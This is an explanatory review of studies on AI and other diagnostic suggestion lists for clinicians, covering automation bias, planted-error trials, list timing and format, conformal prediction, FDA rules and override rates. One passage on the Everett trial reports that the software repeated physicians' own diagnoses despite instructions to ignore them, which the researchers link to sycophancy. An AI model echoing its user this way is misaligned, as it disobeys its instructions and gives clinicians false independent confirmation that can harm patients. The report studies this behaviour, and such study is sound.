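Psychologists have long known that people find it easier to confirm an idea than to refute it. *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this applies to doctors, without using any software. Twenty-four residents read six written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and judged whether the suggestion was right. Three suggestions were correct and three were wrong. On average, the residents accepted 2.21 of the three correct suggestions (74%) but rejected only 1.42 of the three wrong ones (47%), slightly fewer than the 1.5 expected from random guessing.

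*Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (2012), by the same group, describes a second experiment with 38 other residents. Half saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. The researchers expected a run of correct suggestions to make the residents less vigilant, but the order made no significant difference, perhaps because four cases are too few to build trust.

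The residents again did better with correct suggestions, accepting about 80% of them. They accepted 52% of the wrong ones according to the paper's text, but a calculation from its average scores gives about 41%.

Either figure is high, given how well residents did on these cases without suggestions. In a pilot, 15 participants had the same 75 seconds per case, had to name the diagnosis themselves, and were right on 82% of the cases that later came with wrong suggestions. If the residents in the main experiment were about as able, no more than 18% would have been wrong unaided, yet 41% accepted a wrong diagnosis. The suggestion therefore probably misled at least 23%.

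Choosing between "agree" and "disagree" is simpler than working from a list, where a doctor can accept one item and still keep others in mind. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues studied the use of a list, again without AI, in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. Ninety medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness and could order up to 30 tests for each. Some students had a printed list of 17 possible causes in alphabetical order. The list had two versions, each containing the correct diagnosis for a different three patients. Every patient therefore appeared with both a right and a wrong list, so the wrong-list cases were no harder than the others.

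| | No list | List with the answer | List without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnosis | 49% | 75% | 43% |
| Confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 73 | 68 |
| Time per case | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 52 s | 4 min 20 s |

The 26-point gain from a right list was statistically significant, but the 6-point loss from a wrong one was not (p = 0.60). These figures give a break-even share of 6 / (26 + 6), or 19%. This is lower than in the Japanese trial, mainly because a right list helped the students much more.

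The researchers told the students that the list might be incomplete, which may have limited the harm. The students also spent longest on the cases with wrong lists, presumably because nothing on the list fitted. Yet they were more confident in their answers than students without a list, though slightly less often right. A clinic will therefore learn little about whether a list was right by asking its doctors if the list made them more confident.

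### A model with a bias

A biased model repeatedly makes the same mistake about the same kind of patient, whereas random errors mislead doctors about different patients each time. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately built biased models for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

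Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. It would have wrongly rated pneumonia as likely in an 82-year-old who had heart failure instead, whatever her symptoms were.

Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (95% interval, 7.2 to 15.5). The study was much larger than the Japanese trial, and it leaves little doubt that wrong output can make clinicians less accurate than they would be alone.

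Some clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which part of the X-ray the model had based its answer on. For a biased model, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as an elderly patient's low bone density. With heatmaps, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points instead of 11.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

At these rates, one patient with a biased prediction cancels the benefit for about four patients with standard predictions (11.3 / 2.9 = 3.9). This ratio can't be compared directly with the 41% break-even share, because the standard model was also sometimes wrong. If a product has this bias and a fifth of a hospital's patients are over 80, its average effect on accuracy could be close to zero even though it makes diagnoses for the oldest patients considerably less accurate.

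### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether wrong advice from a language model misleads doctors trained to use one. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three vignettes. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

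| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of an error because half the advice given to the second group was sound. If those physicians did as well as the other group on the three unaltered vignettes, their first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the flawed ones, a fall of 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice did not affect the rest, the fall among those who read it was about 40 points.

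The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that advice with errors is worse than none. The earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had such a group, but the two trials are too different for a reliable comparison. Physicians who used GPT-4o scored 71.4% in the earlier trial and 84.9% with the error-free advice in this one, so the trials clearly differed in more than the planted errors. Physicians without a language model scored 42.6% in the earlier trial, 30 points below those given advice that was wrong half the time in this one, but that gap is not a reliable measure of the advice's effect.

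### Automation bias or bad information

The trial's abstract attributes the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that lower scores are the ordinary effect of bad information, and that the right response is calibrated trust, meaning relying on the software as much as it deserves. They argue that a false laboratory result would also have lowered the scores, and that nobody would call that automation bias.

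The dispute is partly about what the trial measured. Automation bias is a failure to check the advice, but the primary and secondary outcomes both measured accuracy. A physician who checked the advice thoroughly and still missed a subtle error would have scored as low as one who copied it.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the same wrong advice does more harm when doctors think it comes from AI. The 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians in the study each read eight chest X-rays accompanied by advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

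Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Labelling the advice as AI did not significantly affect either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated advice with that label lower but followed it just as much. This is good evidence for the bad-information view. The experiments with suggestions and printed checklists also support it, since neither involved a machine.

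An experiment from Zwaan's own research group complicates the comparison with human advice. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave Dutch medical interns referral letters that contained a correct diagnosis, a wrong one or none. Average accuracy among the 39 interns in the analysis was 0.57 with a correct suggestion, 0.51 with a wrong one and 0.46 with none. Wrong suggestions did not measurably lower accuracy, but the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect, since correct suggestions did not measurably raise it either. Interns considered fewer alternatives when given any suggestion, an average of about 1.5 compared with 1.85 without one.

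The best recent data don't fit the strongest version of automation bias, in which doctors defer to the machine blindly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions before and after seeing a language model's answer and passages from its sources. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. Chanda and colleagues argue that blind deference would have brought this last figure close to zero.

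Physicians' resistance to wrong answers depended heavily on the citations. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited passages supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have been persuaded first and then judged the citations generously. Still, the result suggests that physicians do check the model's advice, and that an irrelevant but convincing citation can mislead them.

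A doctor can have calibrated trust in a list, meaning that she trusts it to the right degree overall, and still follow it into errors. Suppose the software is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, the doctor alone is right for 800, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she always follows the software, she gains 180 correct diagnoses and loses 80, so her accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. In a test with wrong lists, however, she would follow every one. It would be unfair to call this a failure of judgement if she cannot tell which lists are wrong.

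If a clinician could recognize half of the 100 wrong lists without rejecting any right ones, she could keep about 40 of the 80 correct diagnoses she would otherwise lose. To do that, she needs to know where the software fails rather than its average accuracy. For example, it may often omit asthma or overestimate the likelihood of pneumonia in the elderly. Twenty hours of general training did not give the physicians in the Lahore trial enough of this knowledge.

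The evidence therefore favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's explanation of the cause, but that doesn't make the harm any smaller. A misleading list can also reach every doctor in a clinic, while a colleague's bad suggestion usually affects one patient. In *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, Rodman and Zwaan want researchers to ask whether doctor and AI together do better than human reasoning alone. That is a sensible question, and the Lahore trial needed a group without AI to answer it.

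### What better models change

The models in these experiments are old or weak by current standards, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. Chanda and colleagues compared five models using the same retrieval system. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 was wrong 7.0% of the time and Gemma 3, the weakest model, 14.5%. On open-ended questions based on case reports published after the models' training, GPT-5 was wrong 19.5% of the time and Gemma 3 39.8%. Newer models have since outperformed GPT-5.

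Fewer wrong lists mean fewer patients harmed, even if each wrong list does as much harm as before. The table below applies the point estimates from the Japanese trial to 1,000 patients.

| Lists that are right | Diagnoses gained | Diagnoses lost | Net | Net if a loss counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57 | 40 | +17 | −63 |
| 70% | 80 | 24 | +56 | +8 |
| 90% | 102 | 8 | +94 | +78 |
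| 95% | 108 | 4 | +104 | +96 |

The lung pathology trial shows a similar pattern in real data. The software was wrong in only 2.3% of the assisted diagnoses, and pathologists changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one 477 times. The final diagnosis matched the software's mistake 93 times, but in 81 of those cases the same pathologist had also been wrong without the software. The software can therefore have turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in at most 12 cases.

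It is much less clear that each wrong output does less harm when such outputs are rarer. The pathologists ended up with the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 cases where the software was wrong, so at most 39 of their unassisted diagnoses can have been right. They abandoned 12 of those, or at least 31%. In the dermatology study, whose model was wrong on roughly one question in seven, physicians abandoned a right answer in 17 of 48 such cases, or 35%. These figures give no sign that doctors resist wrong output better when it is rarer, though the two specialties are very different.

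A better model could make each mistake more harmful, because the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot and doctors who have seen hundreds of good lists may stop looking for bad ones. The experiment with four correct suggestions in a row was far too short to test this. The later trial of warning signals with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doesn't settle the question either, because both groups received planted errors.

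Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* arguing that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. The dermatology results are compatible with this, since physicians did not exceed the model's accuracy even with its help. But they kept 31 correct answers that the model would have got wrong, and a clinic that removed the physicians would lose those.

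A vendor may replace the model behind a list without changing anything the clinician sees. The old test results no longer apply, because the new model will fail on different patients. The clinic should collect the new model's mistakes, particularly its missed dangerous diagnoses, and repeat the test with them.

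## Deciding when and how to show the list

The coughing woman's clinician might see the software's five diagnoses before the visit, halfway through it or only after writing down her own diagnosis. The list could also be longer or shorter, or include percentages, reasons or warnings. Changing when the list appears or what it includes costs a developer much less than training a better model. Researchers have tested several of these choices, though mostly one at a time and on written cases.

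### Who goes first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared showing physicians the AI's list before or after they had assessed the case themselves. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American physicians each had an hour for up to six written cases, taken from those Goh and colleagues had used. GPT-4, given detailed instructions, produced five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps per case.

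Physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the software and read its opinion before giving their own. Those in the AI-second group first answered using ordinary references, then pasted in the case and their answers, and could then revise those answers. The software could also show a table comparing the two opinions, with comments on each diagnosis.

| | Average score | Gain over no AI (95% interval) |
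|---|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

These are marks for reasoning, so 85% is not the share of cases that physicians diagnosed correctly. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). That favours showing the list first, but Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory, and this comparison was one of several.

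The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% is the AI-second group's score before seeing the software's opinion, so that group's gain includes any benefit from reviewing the case a second time. After they saw the opinion, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The AI-first physicians recorded nothing before reading the software's opinion, so it is unknown how often it led them to replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

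Putting the physician first had an unexpected drawback, because the software then often repeated the physician's diagnoses. In a random sample of 58 cases, the software's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 cases (48%) when the physician had gone first, compared with 1 of 29 (3%) when the software had, although the model's instructions were to disregard the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues relate this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. They thought of the analysis only after the trial, and the sample was small, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

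Suppose the coughing woman's clinician types "bronchitis, asthma, reflux" and the software returns all three. That leaves only two of the five places for pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. The clinician may also take the overlap as independent confirmation, even though the software has partly repeated her own answer.

The remedy is for software to make the list from the patient's answers before the clinician types anything, then hide it until she has recorded her own view. Intake products such as K Health's already make their lists without the clinician's opinion. A clinician using a general chatbot can get much the same protection by pasting in the case without her diagnosis.

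Everett and colleagues credit the gains to their software's design, because physicians using ordinary ChatGPT had gained only 2 points in the earlier trial. But 32% of participants in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time, while 8% of those in the Everett trial had never used it. Including a group that used ordinary ChatGPT in the Everett trial would have shown how much the design contributed.

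### Early suggestions and late reminders

In the British trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues, GPs who saw a list after diagnosing did barely better than those who saw none (65% correct against 63%). Another group read the patient's record and main complaint, then saw the list before asking any questions. They were right in 69% of cases, a statistically significant gain over no list and roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Two Principles of Diagnostic Support* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2012), an interim report of the same trial, suggests that the later list helped less because it is hard to make physicians question a diagnosis once they have settled on it.

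The early list had 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, always included the correct one, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. Unlike a ranked top five, it gave the GPs no "most likely" item to anchor on. The trial is good evidence for an early reminder of the possibilities, but it can't show what an early list does when it is ranked and wrong.

Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) later ran an experiment closer to real practice, reported in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*. They built an early list into a commercial record system and had 34 London GPs see actors playing patients. The list put common conditions first and changed order as the GP entered symptoms. Diagnostic accuracy was 49.5% without the list and 58.3% with it. With the list, consultations lasted less than a minute longer on average, and GPs did not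 order significantly more tests. Every GP used the list in the second of two sessions, so practice could have contributed to the gain, although accuracy did not measurably improve from case to case within either session.

In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) seem to have found the opposite. They randomly assigned 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practising physicians to two groups. Both used Isabel, a commercial program that suggests diagnoses from a few typed symptoms, but one group used it after reading only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and the other after reading the whole case. Participants listed as many diagnoses as they liked at three points in each of 16 cases.

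| Correct diagnosis on the participant's list | Isabel early | Isabel late |
|---|---|---|
| After the main complaint | 12% | 11% |
| After using Isabel early | 19% | |
| After reading the whole case | 25% | 21% |
| After using Isabel late | | 30% |

The late group finished 5 points ahead (interval 1 to 8). But its 9-point gain from using Isabel includes the effect of a second look, because nobody revised their list without Isabel. Doctors in the AMIE trial gained 8 points without that trial's software, so Isabel itself could have contributed much less than 9.

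The effect of early use is better judged by comparing the two groups after both had read the whole case, when only the early group had used Isabel. The early group scored 25% and the other group 21%. Nearly all of the difference came from the students, who scored 24% with early use and 13% without. Residents scored 27% and 25%, and practising physicians scored 25% in both groups. An early list may help people who don't yet think of many diagnoses themselves, but do little for others.

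The apparently conflicting results for late lists can be explained by what participants had to record. The British GPs had to name one diagnosis, so a late suggestion helped only if it replaced the one they had chosen. The Canadian participants could add a suggestion to a list of any length without losing anything. Sibbald and colleagues favour this explanation. A late list may therefore widen the differential without changing the clinician's final diagnosis. That is still useful for a dangerous diagnosis if the clinician then orders the test.

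The strongest argument against showing the list first comes from a dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, nearly 800 people took part, from members of the public to primary care physicians. Participants, even the physicians, deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming a judgement, particularly if it came with a written explanation. The account doesn't include the size of the effect for physicians.

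Deferring more to the list helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong, so the best time to show it depends on how accurate it is at that point in the visit. For a ranked list of five, a reasonable compromise is for the clinician to hear the patient's story, record a provisional differential and then see the list while the patient is still there, so she can still ask about a swollen calf and order a test. An unranked reminder of dangerous diagnoses could appear earlier, since it doesn't present any of them as likely. No trial described here tested this combination.

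The list should also appear without doctors asking for it, because they often don't know when they need help. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial in which junior doctors in children's clinics looked at Isabel's advice only about 2% of the time.

### Five items or as many as it takes

A fixed list of five diagnoses is too long for some patients and too short for others. If a woman says it burns when she urinates, four of the five will probably be unhelpful. But if a man says only that he has been tired for months, the sixth and seventh possibilities may matter as much as the fourth.

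Conformal prediction is one way to let the list's length vary. This statistical method includes every diagnosis that scores above a cut-off. The developer uses past cases to set the cut-off so that lists will include the true diagnosis in a chosen share of future cases, called the coverage. The example below uses 90% coverage and 19 past patients.

1. Take 19 patients whose true diagnoses are known and whom the developer did not use to train the software.
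2. Run the software on each and write down the score it gave the *true* diagnosis, wherever that diagnosis ranked.
3. Sort the 19 scores from lowest to highest. Suppose they begin 0.03, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.15.
4. Use the second-lowest score, 0.08, as the cut-off.
5. For each new patient, list every diagnosis that scores 0.08 or more.

Setting the cut-off at the second-lowest of the 19 past patients' scores, 0.08, gives a 10% chance of missing the diagnosis of a new patient from the same population. The score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when it is ranked with the other 19. The list will miss her diagnosis only if its score is below 0.08, which puts it in one of the two lowest places, and the chance of that is 2 in 20. In general, with n past patients and an acceptable miss rate of α, the cut-off is the kth-lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

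The table applies the cut-off to three new patients.

| Complaint | Scores | Length of list |
|---|---|---|
| Burning urination | Bladder infection 0.93, yeast infection 0.04 | 1 |
| Cough | Cold 0.34, bronchitis 0.27, pneumonia 0.14, asthma 0.10, reflux 0.08, heart failure 0.04, pulmonary embolism 0.02 | 5 |
| Tiredness | Anaemia 0.18, depression 0.16, underactive thyroid 0.14, sleep apnoea 0.12, diabetes 0.11, viral infection 0.10, kidney disease 0.08 | 7 |

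A long list now shows the clinician that the software could not narrow the case down. The scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities, so the method can work even with the unreliable percentages that language models produce, although bad scores lead to long lists. But a developer who cuts every list off at five loses the guarantee, because the tired man's kidney disease would be left off.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, in which people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. The tasks were not medical, so the result is only a reason to run the same trial with clinicians.

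The guarantee's most important limitation is that it holds only on average across all patients. Like top-five accuracy, coverage can be high even if the software never lists pulmonary embolism.

A developer can fix this by setting a separate cut-off for each dangerous diagnosis, using only patients who had it. To promise that the tool will list 95% of pulmonary embolisms, the developer needs at least 19 such patients, and to promise 99%, at least 99. With fewer, the tool must put embolism on every list to keep the promise. Even with enough patients, the cut-off may be very low. If the lowest score among the 19 were 0.01, embolism would appear on the coughing woman's list and on the lists of many people who only have colds. A clinic might prefer to show embolism on a separate line headed "rule out" instead of ranking it sixth.

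The guarantee also averages over the possible sets of past patients. A developer who happened to draw an unusually easy set of 19 would set the cut-off too high. With so few patients, the true coverage has about a 1 in 12 chance of being below 80%. With 1,000 patients, the true coverage will usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

The guarantee also requires new patients to resemble those used to set the cut-off. A flu season, a second clinic or a new version of the model can break it, and the developer then has to set the cut-off again. If clinicians who had seen an earlier list supplied the "true" diagnoses, the method guarantees only agreement with those clinicians. Coverage also doesn't measure whether anyone reads as far as the seventh item. The software can also withhold the list when its uncertainty is too high, as the Cedars-Sinai system does in some visits.

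### Probabilities and reasons

A list of diagnoses may be more useful if it includes probabilities. In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), clinicians diagnosed pictures of skin lesions with different displays of an image classifier's output. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the display gave a probability for each of seven diagnoses. Neither a single probability of malignancy nor a set of similar pictures with known diagnoses improved accuracy.

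The clinicians were choosing among seven diagnoses, and the display that helped them covered the same seven. It therefore matched the question and could not omit the answer. A top-five list drawn from hundreds of conditions has neither advantage. The study also found that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested a format much closer to current products. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each, from a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists had no AI help, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step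 reasoning.

| Format | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% first, 80% in the first five |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% |

The ranked list had no measurable benefit, although it contained the right diagnosis as often as the step-by-step answer did. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 63% of the time if its explanation was sound and 80% of the time if it wasn't. They matched a wrong answer only 25% to 31% of the time in the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. They also argue that step-by-step reasoning makes the flaw in a wrong answer easier to find.

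Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence against lists than it first appears. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases in the list format and in four with step-by-step reasoning, so radiologists using the two formats faced different errors. Some would also have made the list's mistakes without AI. On the cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, radiologists with the list scored 95.8% and those with step-by-step reasoning 94.0%, compared with 77.6% for those without AI.

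Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison excludes the cases in which the AI's help mattered most. They also adjusted for whether each answer was correct, and step-by-step reasoning still performed better. A cleaner experiment would present the same prewritten answers in each format.

A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, explanations from a language model improved the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale, according to Columbia DBMI, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu thinks this is because experts can check the reasoning against what they already know, while less experienced readers may treat it as further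 evidence.

The reason given for a diagnosis is most useful if the clinician can check it. "Pneumonia: fever for four days, no oxygen reading recorded" gives her a fact to confirm with the patient and a measurement to take. If the list says "Pneumonia: the overall picture is highly suggestive", she can only trust the software. The list should give as much space to the evidence against each diagnosis as to the evidence for it, because a clinician who has anchored on the first item needs a reason to drop it.

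### Warnings on doubtful answers

A warning can show clinicians which answers to check most carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one with 72 physicians trained to use AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model than those in most of these trials. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

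Half the physicians also saw a two-part warning. One part showed ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. The other showed a rating of the recommendation for the current case, as a number and a red, amber or green light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

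This is a worthwhile gain, about half the size of the 14-point loss from planted errors in the earlier Lahore trial, though the two trials used different models and participants. The physicians saw both parts of the warning together, so the result doesn't show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a model's average accuracy doesn't indicate which three of the six answers are wrong.

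The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more accurate than it is. ChatGPT had not made these mistakes itself, so other good models had a fair chance of spotting them. In a clinic, the errors will be ones that a good model made, and models trained on similar data may make the same ones, in which case the light would be green despite the error.

A traffic light that marks wrong lists green can do more harm than no light. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 lists are wrong and that clinicians normally catch half of those. With the light, they catch 90% of the wrong lists marked red but only 20% of those marked green. If the light marks 70 of the wrong lists red, clinicians miss 31 of the 100 instead of 50. If it marks only 20 red, they miss 66. At these rates, the light reduces the number missed only if it marks at least 43 of the 100 red. A buyer should therefore ask how many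 of the software's past mistakes the light would have marked red, particularly the missed dangerous diagnoses.

### How American law treats a list

The way a product shows its diagnoses can also decide whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding, explains how the agency reads the law's four conditions. All four must hold:

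1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

A list of diagnostic options, ranked or unranked, meets the third condition as long as the developer doesn't intend it to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. A single specific diagnosis doesn't meet it because people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, an agency official explained at a 2022 webinar recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022).

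The January 2026 revision softened this position. Software that gives a single answer still fails the third condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of FDA's examples is software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and shows just one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A conformal list that shrinks to "bladder infection" might qualify for this exception.

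FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change significant but "a bit confusing". FDA can withdraw its leniency from a product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary (DLA Piper, 2026), but a developer whose software always shows several options and meets the other conditions doesn't depend on that leniency.

The radiology experiment gives little support to the agency's reason for preferring lists, though the reason is sensible. Radiologists followed a wrong first item on a list more often than a wrong single answer. The cases differed between formats, so this doesn't refute the agency's view, but ranked lists clearly don't eliminate automation bias.

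Software that shows a list is exempt from regulation only if it also meets the other three conditions. Software that ranks possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality on a scan is a device, and so is software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough, although a questionnaire about the same cough could be exempt. The exemption also covers only recommendations to professionals, so a list shown to patients, as in K Health's app, falls under the agency's other policies.

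The fourth condition, that a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, most affects what appears on the screen. FDA suggests that the developer state whom the software is for and what information it needs, and describe in plain language how it works, which data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show relevant facts and gaps, such as missing or unexpected data. The most important information should come first so that the clinician isn't overloaded.

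A list of five diagnoses with no explanation probably wouldn't count as reviewable. In one of the guidance's examples, a ranked list of depression treatments counts as a device partly because it doesn't identify which studies best match the patient. For the coughing woman, a reviewable list would show which of her answers led the software to rank pneumonia third. It would also show that nobody had measured her oxygen level or asked about her legs, and whether the developer had tested the software on people her age.

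Language models make this condition harder to apply. A model can write a reason for every diagnosis, but Spitzer and colleagues note that these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A clinician can check the stated reason against the patient's record and still not know the real basis for the ranking. The guidance calls for a summary of the method, including any machine learning, but does not settle whether the model's own explanation is enough.

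Urgency also affects whether software counts as a device. The 2026 revision removed time-critical decisions from the third condition, but they still count under the fourth, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides from March. A clinician who has to act at once has no time to review anything, so software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm is a device. This could give a developer an incentive to list pulmonary embolism fifth without an alert, which needs no clearance, even though an alert would be safer for the patient.

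None of the four conditions sets a minimum accuracy, and the fourth requires only that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation, not that she do so. The guidance says only that developers may need to test usability in some cases. Classifying a product as "not a device" therefore settles which rules apply to it, but a hospital still needs the vendor's results from testing clinicians with both correct and incorrect lists, shown in the format its own clinicians will see.

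## Recording overrides and finding out who was right

Overrides are the easiest thing for a clinic to count, because every visit produces a list and a recorded diagnosis that a computer can compare. Kueper's *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support* (2023), an independent editorial on the K Health study, reports an override rate of 15.8% in that study.

A 15% override rate could result from very good or very bad care. Suppose two clinics each have 1,000 visits, and the list includes the true diagnosis in 850 of them. Clinicians at clinic A override the 150 lists that omit it and no others, while those at clinic B override 150 at random.

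| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Right lists overridden | 0 | 128 |
| Wrong lists overridden | 150 | 22 |
| Wrong lists followed | 0 | 128 |
| Override rate | 15% | 15% |

At clinic B, about 255 patients leave with a wrong diagnosis because their clinician either rejected a list that included the correct one or picked from a list that didn't. At clinic A, there may be no wrong diagnoses, although a clinician who rightly rejects a list can still make a different wrong diagnosis.

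Hospitals have met this problem before with drug alerts, the pop-up warnings about allergies and interactions. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that doctors in some hospitals override more than 90% of them. Many of those overrides are probably right. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* checked 382 alerts against patients' records and found that only 28 were clinically relevant, though it deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. But overriding can become a habit that makes doctors miss the few alerts that matter.

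### Who was right at Cedars-Sinai

Finding out who was right requires reviewing the cases, as Zeltzer and colleagues did for 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect in June and July 2024 by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. The AI and the 18 physicians agreed fully in 262 visits (56.8%). Full agreement meant matching on the type of diagnosis, the prescription down to the dose, the laboratory tests and any referral. A physician who accepted the AI's "bladder infection" but chose another antibiotic counted as disagreeing, so the other 43.2% is not a rate of overridden diagnoses.

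Four experienced physicians reviewed all 199 disagreements and a sample of the agreed visits. Two of them read each case independently, which took about 20 minutes, and graded both sides as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their grades for either side were more than one step apart, a third reviewer joined them.

| Reviewers' verdict | Share of visits (95% interval) |
|---|---|
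| AI better | 20.8% (17.8 to 24.0) |
| Physician better | 11.3% (9.0 to 14.2) |
| Equal | 67.9% (64.8 to 70.9) |
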